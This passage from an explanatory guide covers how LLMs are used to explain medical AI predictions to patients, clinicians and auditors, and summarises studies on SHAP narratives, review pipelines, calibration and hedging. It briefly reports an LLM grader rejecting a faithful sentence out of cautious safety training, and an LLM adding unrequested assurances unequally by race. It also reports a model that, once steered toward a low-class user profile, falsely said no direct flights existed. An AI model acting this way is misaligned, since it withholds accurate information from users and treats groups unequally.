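The same method gives +21 points for troponin and −6 for the ECG. For a model with n inputs, the general formula is:

contribution of input i = sum over every set S of the other inputs of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here f(S) is the model's estimate from only the inputs in S, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the fraction gives each set the weight it would have in an average over all orders of adding the inputs. The contributions always add up to the prediction, in this case 20 + 21 − 7 − 6 = 28.

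Even a correct contribution is easy to misstate in words. A contribution of −7 should not become "Your kidney disease makes a heart attack less likely," because kidney disease generally raises the risk. A better sentence would be "The calculator gave your troponin result less weight because kidney disease can also raise troponin." The three contributions alone don't include that reason, so the designer has to supply it to the LLM or forbid the LLM to give one.

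### Filled-in sentences and single prompts

The most controlled kind of template is a sentence with gaps, such as "[Input] lowered the estimate by [number] points." A program fills the gaps, so the wording always matches the evidence. The text is often stiff and can't answer questions the designer didn't expect.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues) compared filled-in sentence templates with text that an LLM wrote from the same information, in conversations about AI predictions. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate answers from 20 dialogues about loan approvals and diabetes risk.

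| Rating | Experts, filled-in | Experts, LLM | Laypeople, filled-in | Laypeople, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, answers about SHAP | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts and laypeople both found the LLM's text more useful. The experts rated it significantly less accurate, while the laypeople's accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. Laypeople preferred the LLM's version even when it described SHAP contributions, where the experts saw the most errors.

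The errors occurred because the LLM sometimes fell back on the usual meaning of the colours and signs in SHAP charts. The original system had flipped the charts' axis so that a positive bar always meant good news for the user, and the prompt explained this. When the source material consisted of written arguments about diabetes or credit, the experts rated the LLM about as accurate as the filled-in sentences (4.60 and 4.52). A designer can therefore reduce the risk by writing "lowers the estimate by 7 points" in the evidence, so that the model doesn't have to interpret a minus sign.

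The study used only five LLM answers for each kind of explanation. Raters agreed very little about factual correctness, and a technical fault hid the SHAP charts from some of them. Feustel and colleagues note that their filled-in sentences were rather technical, so better-written ones might have lost by a smaller margin.

Designers can write a single prompt that includes the evidence, the intended reader and a request for an explanation. They can also add a few sample texts for the LLM to imitate. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used this method to explain predictions about house prices, exam results, poisonous mushrooms and harmful PDF files. For one house, living space had a SHAP contribution of $16,382.07, and the LLM wrote that the 2,090 square feet added roughly $16,400 to the price.

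The samples improved style but reduced accuracy. Without samples, the explanations scored 4.0 out of 4 for accuracy and 2.5 for matching the desired style. With five hand-written samples, accuracy fell to 3.1 and style rose to 3.6. The best overall mix was one hand-written sample and three LLM-generated samples that an automatic grader had passed, which scored 3.8 for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect that hand-written samples can contain gaps and mistakes that the LLM then copies. A hospital that asks its doctors for samples should check them as strictly as it checks the output.

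### A staged pipeline: XstrAI

A pipeline divides the work among several LLM calls. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built one called XstrAI, which writes separate explanations for patients, clinicians and data scientists. They tried it on two statistical models that predict diabetes and stroke from health data. It works in four steps:

1. **Evidence record.** A program stores the prediction, the SHAP contributions, the meaning of each input and the limits on what the text may claim. All three explanations start from this record, and no later step can change it.
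2. **Planning.** An LLM called the Framer chooses the order of the facts, the tone and the cautions for one audience. The reader never sees this plan.
3. **Writing.** A second LLM role, the Narrator, writes the text. The record determines what it may say, and the plan determines how. It may not diagnose, predict the course of an illness, recommend treatment or claim that an input caused the disease.
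4. **Reviewing.** The Reviewer, which runs on a different LLM from the other two, compares the text with the record and the plan. It checks the facts, the direction and relative size of the contributions, the distinction between a model's output and a diagnosis, the safety of the wording, and the fit with the reader.

The Reviewer scores the text from 1 to 5 and either accepts it or sends it back to the Framer, the Narrator or both. It can send text back at most twice, so a reader gets the first, second or third version. XstrAI keeps every version and review, so the hospital's auditor could see how a text was produced.

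A stroke case shows why the last step is useful. The Narrator had listed all the main inputs for the patient under the heading "Why the model said that", but two of them, hypertension and gender, had pushed the prediction away from stroke. The Reviewer gave the text 2 out of 5, kept the plan, and told the Narrator to separate the inputs that raised the prediction from those that lowered it. A human reader could easily have missed the mistake, because hypertension is a well-known cause of strokes.

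Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI with 11 alternatives on 208 cases. The alternatives included general prompts, single prompts that named the audience, general prompts followed by a reviewer, and their own version of Explingo. Three other LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1) ranked all the texts for each audience.

| Intended reader | XstrAI's rank out of 14 texts | Closest competitor | Agreement among the three LLM judges |
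|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1st | Single prompt naming the patient | High |
| Clinician | 1st | General prompt naming no audience | Low |
| Data scientist | 3rd | Two single prompts naming the data scientist, ranked 1st and 2nd | High |

Judging by the rankings, XstrAI would beat its closest competitor about 85% of the time among patients and clinicians. Data scientists mostly want every value, rank and direction, and one dense prompt supplies those well, so a pipeline that may need nine LLM calls is hard to justify for them.

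The judges ranked XstrAI's patient text first, but it did worse on a check of whether the text gave the right direction for each contribution. When another LLM extracted the directions from the texts, they matched the evidence 70% of the time for XstrAI's patient version, compared with 99% for the single prompts that named the patient. Some of the gap may come from omissions. XstrAI deliberately leaves raw values out of its patient texts and scored zero for stating them correctly, so the scoring seems to count missing information as wrong. Even so, a patient who can't tell whether an input raised or lowered her risk is missing an important part of the explanation.

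XstrAI also reordered the inputs for patients, moving those a person can change, such as weight, up by an average of 0.6 places and others, such as age, down by 0.3. The new order may be more useful, but readers tend to assume that the first factor is the most important. A template that reorders the facts should label the list accordingly, for example "Things you may be able to change".

The patient text was not especially simple either. It scored 12.1 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the American school grade needed to read a text. Grade 12 is the last year of high school. The texts that single prompts produced for patients scored 10.4 with one LLM and 12.8 with the other. The scale measures only the length of words and sentences, so a low score doesn't prove that a text is easy. For example, one of the texts for data scientists scored 8.5.

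Finally, 15 people, five for each audience, rated six XstrAI texts each. The "patients" were laypeople without medical or technical training. They gave the texts 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable, 3.5 for usefulness and 3.0 for increasing their trust. Clinicians gave 4.7, 4.3 and 4.1, and data scientists gave 3.9, 3.6 and 3.3. Nobody in the survey saw a competing text, so the ratings can't show whether people share the LLM judges' preference for XstrAI. The clinicians' higher trust isn't clearly a good result, because the diabetes model was right only 68% of the time.

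### Catching plausible falsehoods

LLMs often reverse the direction of a feature's contribution to a prediction when the true direction sounds wrong. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, call the result a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the evidence. They had five LLMs explain 400 unfavourable predictions about loans, employees, school pupils and law students, and included the three largest SHAP contributions in each prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the direction correctly 98.6% of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4%, and the two smallest models 76.2% and 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the LLM presented something in the person's favour as a reason against them.

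In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 explanations, associating longer experience with stability and commitment. Because more women than men had that amount of experience, the LLM got the direction of the most important input right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding gender from the LLM does not solve this kind of error, because it comes from how the LLM interprets years of experience. In the heart case, an LLM could make a similar mistake by writing that kidney disease raised the calculator's estimate.

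A caution can also do harm by taking up space that other information needs. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 added an assurance that race and gender had played no part to 38% of the explanations for non-white law school applicants, but to only 12% of those for white applicants. The explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with an assurance mentioned 11% of the less important inputs, compared with 24% for those without one. The assurances almost disappeared when the researchers withheld race and gender from the LLM. If the law requires such a statement, the designer can give everyone the same short sentence and not count it towards the word limit.

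Programs can catch many reversed contributions. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had an LLM list the rank, direction and value that each explanation gave for every input, without judging the explanation. A simple program then compared the list with the SHAP table and returned any mismatches to the writer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of explanations containing an error fell from 30 out of 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. The improvement was large partly because they started with the worst of four batches.

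They also tried adding an LLM that made the text flow better, but the order of importance then became less accurate on four of their five datasets. The factual check should therefore come after the last stylistic edit. The extraction step also makes mistakes, mostly false alarms, but a majority vote among five LLMs improved the results for four of the five writers.

Another check is to add up the contributions. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes an audit in which the average prediction, the contributions in the text and a remainder for everything else must add up to the stated estimate. Every number in the prose must also come from that calculation. If the text about the heart patient mentions only troponin and kidney disease, the sum is 20 + 21 − 7 = 34, and the missing −6 shows that the writer left out the ECG. This check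 can't detect an invented reason for a contribution.

An LLM can grade the whole text, but the grader needs testing first. Explingo's first grader often missed effects described in the wrong direction if the numbers were right. After Zytek and colleagues added an explicit instruction to check directions, its grades matched human labels on 96% of 50 test explanations. It still made mistakes in some subjects. It rejected a faithful sentence about a mushroom, possibly because safety training had made it cautious about poison. It also seems to have rejected phrases such as "the larger file size" because it had no information about what size was normal. The same problem could arise with "a high troponin level", so the evidence record should include the normal limit of 14 ng/L. When an explanation fails the check, Explingo can show the ordinary SHAP chart instead.

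### Whether well-written narratives help

A text can pass all these checks and still not help anyone decide. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this with explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. In their earlier study, such explanations had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility. For the new paper, they ran five experiments with 2,730 judgments, all made by two LLMs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. The same two LLMs had written the explanations.

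| Task for the LLM judges | Correct without the narrative | Correct with it | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% | No |
| The same task, with a placebo text for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) | No |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | No |
| Estimate the error of a new forecast after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | No |
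| Recognize that a forecast from corrupted inputs is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% | Yes |

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but is unrelated to the case. Here it was a narrative about a different week. The judges' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raises confidence regardless of its content.

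The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The increase with the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance, and both increases were small. In the first experiment, the judges' confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92 as they received more information, but most of the rise came with the SHAP values and accuracy figures, and the narrative did not add significantly to it. There was no significant increase in the other three experiments either.

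The clearest result came from the unusual-input test, in which Lukassen and colleagues altered the records of past consumption so that it looked unusually low in cold weeks and unusually high in warm ones. The model then made forecasts from these false figures. The narratives accurately described how each input had contributed, but they made the bad forecasts look reasonable. The judges recognized 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without the narrative and 15% with it.

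The same thing could happen in the hospital if someone mislabelled a blood sample. The text might correctly state that a troponin of 45 raised the estimate, although the 45 came from another patient. Comparing the text with the SHAP table would not reveal the error. Lukassen and colleagues suggest a separate check for unusual inputs, with any warning placed above the narrative so that fluent prose can't obscure it.

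The first four results may understate how much narratives help people. The LLM judges always received the SHAP values too and could read them without help, so the prose gave them little new information. A patient who can't interpret "+21" may gain much more from a sentence. The section on testing covers whether LLMs can stand in for human readers at all.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 participants seven charts explaining AI predictions, once with and once without an LLM's text beside them. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Participants who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. But the researchers did not test whether participants read the charts correctly or would have rejected a wrong prediction, and they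 acknowledge that the text may have created only an illusion of understanding.

Their template may have encouraged trust in another way. It had six parts: what the AI does, what kind of chart it is, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and what it means in practice. It also included instructions to present the chart as a decision support tool and to mention any known improvements in accuracy. The LLM's text about a faulty circuit board therefore ended with the claim that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That claim could increase a reader's trust even if they had never looked at the chart. The first four parts would make a good template for the second layer, where a reader has chosen to open a chart, but the instruction to mention accuracy improvements is better suited to advertising.

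### A template for the patient

The patient in the emergency department doesn't need the calculator's contributions, because her decision about the angiogram doesn't depend on them. The template below, which nobody has tested on patients, answers the questions she is likely to ask. It uses filled-in sentences where an error could hurt her and leaves two parts for the LLM to write.

| Part, in this order | What it must contain | Who chooses the words |
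|---|---|---|
| The situation | What the doctor is checking, and that the diagnosis is unconfirmed | Fixed, with the doctor's name from the record |
| The finding | The high protein level and both possible causes | The LLM, from the record and an approved passage |
| The next step | When the second blood test is, and what it should settle | Fixed, with the time from the record |
| Warning signs | When to call a nurse | Fixed, in words a cardiologist has approved |
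| The assistant's part | That a program made the suggestion and can be wrong, and that the doctor decides with her | Fixed |
| Her decision | What an angiogram is for, the risk to her kidneys, and her right to ask and to refuse | The LLM, from the hospital's leaflet |

The tone should be calm and direct, in short sentences and everyday words. The LLM may not promise an outcome, suggest a drug, give a percentage or describe what the assistant "considered". With these rules, the patient might read:

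> Dr Okafor is checking whether you are having a heart attack. We don't know yet. Your blood test at 2:10 showed a high level of a protein that comes from the heart. A heart attack or your kidney disease can cause this. We will take more blood at 3:10. The new result should help us tell which it is. Tell a nurse straight away if your pain gets worse, or if you feel faint or short of breath. A computer program read your records and suggested a heart attack. The program can be wrong. Dr Okafor will decide on your care with you. You may need an angiogram, an X-ray test that can find a blocked artery in the heart. The dye in this test can harm the kidneys. Ask Dr Okafor about the risks of having it and of not having it. You can say no.

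This text scores at about a third-grade reading level, while XstrAI's patient text scored at twelfth grade on the same scale. A patient in pain may still misunderstand it. The designer can check by asking a few people to read it and explain in their own words what will happen at 3:10 and why.

### A checklist for reviewing the output

A program can do the first three checks on every text, using an LLM to extract the claims where necessary. People should do the rest on a sample before launch and again whenever the hospital changes the model or the template.

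| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Every name, time and number matches the evidence record | The text puts the second blood test at 3:40 |
| Every fact points the same way as in the record | The text gives kidney disease as a sign of a heart attack |
| Any contributions in the text add up to the estimate, with a remainder for the rest | The text mentions +21 and −7 but ends at 28% |
| Words such as "high" rest on a stated normal range | The record contains no limit for troponin |
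| Nothing that could change the reader's decision is missing | The text describes the angiogram but not the risk to her kidneys |
| The text doesn't invent a reason for what a model did | "The program took your kidneys into account" |
| The tone doesn't promote the system | "Our advanced AI helps doctors save lives" |
| Cautions don't crowd out information | Three sentences about data protection replace the warning signs |
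| Errors and omissions are equally rare for different groups of patients | The text omits the right to refuse more often for older patients |
| A warning appears above the text when an input looks wrong | The text calmly explains a result from somebody else's blood |

If a text still fails after two revisions, the system should show the fixed sentences alone and alert the doctor. The patient would have to ask what an angiogram is, but she would still know that nobody has confirmed a heart attack, when her next test is, and when to call for help.

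## Stating confidence and known limits

The patient reads that the program can be wrong, but that is true of every program, so it doesn't help her judge how much to doubt this suggestion. The cardiologist can see that the assistant suggested a heart attack in 19 of 20 runs. This shows only that the assistant's answer is consistent, so a designer shouldn't label it "95% confident". If the assistant misreads high troponin in people with kidney disease, it will probably do so in every run. A confidence statement should include how often the system is right in cases like this one.

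### Where a confidence statement comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to estimate an LLM's confidence: asking the model how confident it is, reading the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and comparing the answers it gives when asked the same question repeatedly. A hospital can also count how often the assistant was right about similar patients.

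The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to add "State your confidence from 0% to 100%" to the prompt. The model generates this number as it does any other text, and the number is often too high even when the answer is wrong. Having the model reason step by step first can help. The phrases that models use unprompted to express confidence are no more reliable. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which expressions such as "obviously" and "I'm not sure" were a poor guide to whether the model was right.

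Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to the candidates for each token it writes. Suppose the assistant must answer A for a heart attack or B for kidney disease, and gives A a probability of 0.72 and B 0.08. Dividing 0.72 by their sum of 0.80 gives a confidence of 90% in A. For free text, the designer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of "true". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Without a step like this, the probabilities mostly reflect wording. A model may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", giving each a low probability although they mean the same thing. It can also give a high probability to a common falsehood.

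Comparing repeated answers by their meaning avoids the wording problem, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

Past accuracy comes closest to what the reader wants to know, but it misleads when the past cases differ from the present one, when there are too few of them, or when the supplier has since changed the model. Similarity to the training data is also hard to turn into a probability. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a skin-cancer classifier with a reliability score, which measures how well the model's internal behaviour on a new image matches its behaviour on the closest training images. One image scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but 11 for reliability. A score that low is a sign that the image is unlike the training images, but a reliability score of 90 would not mean that 90% of such predictions are right.

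### Checking that "90% sure" is right nine times in ten

To check the assistant's figures, the hospital can collect old cases in which it suggested a heart attack and doctors later settled the diagnosis. It then groups the cases by the confidence the assistant stated. These numbers are invented:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Had a heart attack | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 156 | 78% | 12 points too high |
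| 70% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 5 points too high |
| 50% | 100 | 52 | 52% | 2 points too low |

At this hospital, "90% sure" is right slightly less than eight times in ten, so nobody should see that figure yet. The expected calibration error, which Steyvers and colleagues also used, sums up the table in one number:

error = sum over all groups of (cases in the group ÷ all cases) × |average confidence − share right|

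Here that is (0.5 × 12) + (0.25 × 5) + (0.25 × 2) = 7.75 points.

An assistant can have a low calibration error and still state confidence that doesn't help anyone spot a mistake. If it stated 68% in every case, its calibration error would be almost zero, because 273 of the 400 patients had a heart attack, but the figure would be the same for right and wrong answers. The AUC measures how well confidence separates the two, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The AUC for the table is 0.63, so the assistant's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only a little.

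The average can also hide a group of patients for whom the assistant is much less accurate. Suppose 40 of the 200 patients in the top row had kidney disease, and only 22 of them (55%) had a heart attack, compared with 134 of the other 160 (84%). Correcting "90%" to "78%" would still mislead the cardiologist about a patient with kidney disease. With only 40 cases, the true rate for this group could plausibly be from 40% to 70%, so the screen should show the number of cases as well as the rate.

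The whole check is unreliable with small samples. In 20 cases, a system that is right 90% of the time could easily get anywhere from 16 to 20 right. About 200 cases would narrow the margin to roughly four points either way. The designer can replace the stated confidence with the observed rate, test the corrected figures on fresh cases, and repeat the check whenever the model or prompt changes. If there are too few similar cases, the hospital should say that it doesn't know how often the system is right in such cases.

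### How wording changes what people believe

Steyvers and colleagues studied what people infer about a model's accuracy from its text. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and mainly asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all old models now.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. The explanations therefore left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong. The choice of questions may account for some of the overestimate, but not for people's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers spread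 the questions fairly evenly over the models' confidence levels, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and people used to a more accurate chatbot would naturally guess too high.

In another experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, but also with length. Long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) produced more confidence than short ones (24 to 34 words), which produced more than a nine-word statement with no reasons. People distinguished right from wrong answers no better with the long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with the bare statement (0.57). A word limit in a narrative template therefore saves reading time and also limits the confidence that comes from length alone.

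The researchers then looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's token-based confidence. For these responses, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence.

Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. People also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, theirs was right 33% of the time and the LLM's was right 39% of the time. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on an answer they doubted. A cardiologist who doubts the assistant has more options, such as waiting for a blood test.

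Kim and colleagues had already tested whether a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" changes people's decisions. In their experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For some of these people, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person or in a general form such as "It's not clear, but".

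| What people saw | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with a general hedge | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with a first-person hedge | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. People without AI did best, which is unsurprising given how often the AI was wrong.

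The hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers, so they couldn't show people which answers were wrong. They may have worked by making people more careful overall. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person hedge group still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models. General caution helps when half of the answers are wrong, but with a system that is right nine times in ten, it could lead people to reject more right answers than wrong ones. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system, at 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25.

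Confident wording has the opposite effect. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people answers to six factual questions, with reasons that ended in a confident sentence, a hesitant one or neither. Half of the reasons contained a planted error, and the closing sentence did not depend on whether there was one.

| Closing sentence | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (1 to 5) |
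|---|---|---|
| Confident | 96% | 4.14 |
| None | 91% | 3.97 |
| Hesitant | 84% | 3.75 |

In the example Sun and colleagues give, the answer is correct even when the reasons are not. Accepting an answer was therefore not necessarily a mistake, so the study can't show whether any of the sentences improved decisions. It does show that a designer can change users' trust with little effort and no added evidence. Whether the reasons appeared immediately, after a delay or behind a button made no significant difference, but with only about 23 people per format, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

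### Disclaimers, highlights and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with an LLM's advice. The 400 participants answered two hard law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random.

One group saw ordinary advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw words with a low token probability highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw only the argument or the steps of the calculation, without the final answer. The table covers the admission questions and includes only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

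| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean people followed right and wrong advice equally often. Highlighting and withholding the answer both significantly reduced overreliance. But people also seemed to follow right advice less often, although that drop was not significant. Neither method significantly improved the ratio.

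Only the disclaimer improved the ratio, and that result is fragile because it barely reached significance (p = 0.04), was one of many comparisons, and rests on two questions. With the jars, no method improved the ratio. Withholding the final number made people less likely to move towards bad advice (57% of cases, down from 85%), but also towards good advice (67%, down from 91%). On both tasks, the groups' final answers were about equally accurate.

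The disclaimer was also identical on every answer, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it, as hospital staff do with frequent false alarms. A nine-minute experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through a month of shifts.

Across all the groups, confidence on the admission questions rose more after people made the wrong choice about the advice than after they made the right one. A designer therefore can't assume that a doctor who feels surer after reading an explanation has used it well.

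### Telling people about limits before they start

Ventura and colleagues tested whether an introduction to a system's limits improves calibration. They gave each of 418 people in the UK one of five introductions, then asked them to rate 15 predictions from the skin-cancer classifier. The fullest introduction explained that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction.

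Calibration here means the distance between a person's trust ratings and the classifier's performance. The researchers measured performance in six ways, including its accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught.

| Introduction | Average trust per case (0 to 100) | Effect on calibration of trust |
|---|---|---|
| No example predictions | 67 | Baseline |
| Two confident predictions | 70 | No significant difference |
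| Two unconfident predictions | 71 | No significant difference |
| One of each | 71 | No significant difference |
| One of each, plus the limits | 73 | Significant difference on three of the six measures |

Disclosing a weakness does not always make people more cautious. People who learned about the system's limits trusted its predictions more than people who saw no examples, perhaps because the frank warning made the system seem honest. However, the researchers call the differences inconsistent, and higher trust is better calibrated only if the system's reliability justifies it.

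Which set of 15 cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than information given in advance, but some of this gap comes from their method. Most of the performance measures depended on which cases people saw, so calibration would have differed between the sets even if everyone had given identical ratings. The gap was much smaller for the trust ratings themselves, where the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction 5.4%.

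Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they had little chance to find out when the classifier was wrong. The warning couldn't help much, because it was about altered photos and did not indicate which of the 15 predictions to doubt.

### Choosing a form for each reader

Readers disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though the number looks precise. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. People also interpret words such as "very confident" differently. A count of similar cases, such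 as "22 of 40 patients", at least makes clear what was counted.

In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence and source indicators had a small effect on first impressions. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator, so a statement of confidence may change patients' minds less than a designer hopes.

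The designer also has to choose between one confidence score for the whole answer and one for each claim. Villavicencio and colleagues studied this choice with 192 laypeople, who answered eight medical questions using an LLM that was wrong on half of them. Participants saw either no uncertainty score or one for the whole answer, each reasoning step, or each word.

Scores for each word increased agreement with the LLM from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for each step did not change agreement, but people clicked on the LLM's links in 31.8% of cases, down from 55.7%, and searched the web less. Perhaps people took the detailed diagram of doubts as a sign that somebody had already checked the answer. None of the three displays made people's answers significantly more accurate. The displays also differed in where the scores came from and how they looked, so the level of detail may not be the only cause.

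Confidence scores for anything other than the diagnosis are therefore hard to justify for the cardiologist. The troponin value comes straight from the record, so it needs a date rather than a percentage.

Stating a limit is useful when it applies to the current patient. Doctors soon stop noticing "AI can make mistakes" because it appears on every screen. A warning such as "Less accurate for people with kidney disease" can be reserved for patients whose records show kidney disease, so it gives the doctor a reason to stop and look. The table below is a proposal based on these results, and nobody has tested it on users.

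| Choice | Patient | Cardiologist | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers or words | Words, with what to do next | A count of similar past cases | The full calibration table |
| One figure or several | One statement about the diagnosis | One figure for the diagnosis, and sources for the facts | Separate figures for each patient group and model version |
| Limits | The one that affects her | Those that apply to this patient, with general ones in a lower layer | All known limits, and how the hospital found them |

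### The confidence lines for the heart diagnosis

On the cardiologist's screen, the first line currently reads "Heart attack, not confirmed." With the invented results from the check, it becomes:

> The suggested diagnosis is a heart attack, but it is not confirmed. Of 40 past patients with kidney disease who got this suggestion at the same confidence, 22 had a heart attack.

The line leaves out the assistant's own "90%" because a reader who saw both figures might remember the higher one. The auditor can still find the 90% figure in the third layer.

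In the patient's text, two sentences replace "The program can be wrong":

> This program is often wrong about people with kidney disease. You could still be having a heart attack, so please stay until we have your next blood result.

Without the second sentence, she might take the first as good news and go home. The designer can check for this misreading by asking a few readers whether it would be safe for her to leave.

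Both lines stop applying when the second troponin result arrives. The 40 past patients had had only one test when the assistant made its suggestion, so the count doesn't measure how well the assistant reads two results. Once the second result is in, the screen should remove the figure unless the hospital has also checked the assistant on patients with both results.

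## Adapting the explanation to the role and the person

The cardiologist sees a count of past patients and the patient sees a sentence in plain words, so the system has to identify which of them is reading. Role routing, one of TAXAL's design patterns, uses a profile of the reader to choose the version, so if the profile is wrong, the reader gets an explanation meant for someone else.

### Four ways to learn who is reading

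The hospital can take the reader's role from the login, ask readers for their role, let them choose the level of detail, or have the LLM infer the role from the conversation.

| Source | Likely errors | Privacy cost | What the reader can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | It gives the person's job, which may be out of date or beside the point today, and a colleague may be using the same open session | Low, because the hospital already has this information | Usually nothing without an administrator |
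| Direct question | People misread the question, overrate their knowledge, or click anything to get past it | Low, because readers choose what to disclose | The answer, if the question stays within reach |
| Detail control | The reader stays at a level that omits something useful, or the levels hardly differ | Almost none, unless the system stores the setting | The level, but not the facts |
| Inference | The system guesses from vocabulary and stereotypes, and may be wrong more often about some groups | High, because it may guess things the reader never chose to disclose | Nothing, unless the system shows its guess |

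Access to records should depend only on the login, since anyone can type "I'm a doctor". But the login is a poor basis for choosing how to word an explanation, because you can't tell from a job title what someone knows about troponin. The hospital can therefore keep separate settings for access and presentation, and let readers change the presentation setting themselves.

A direct question works best when it is easy to answer, such as "Is this about you or someone in your care?" People may overrate themselves if asked "How good is your medical knowledge?" In an emergency, the system should show the first layer immediately and ask its question beside it.

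### What a chatbot infers about its user

An LLM can represent facts about its user even if no designer planned it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such facts inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They used LLMs to write thousands of conversations with imaginary users whose age, gender, education and social class they had specified. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict one attribute from the model's activations. The probes were right at least 94% of the time on conversations not used in training.

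The profile also affected the answers. The researchers shifted the model's activations towards one kind of user or its opposite and asked 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users for 93% to 100% of the questions. Some shifts changed the information in the answers as well as the style. The model had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a shift towards low social class it stated that there were no direct flights.

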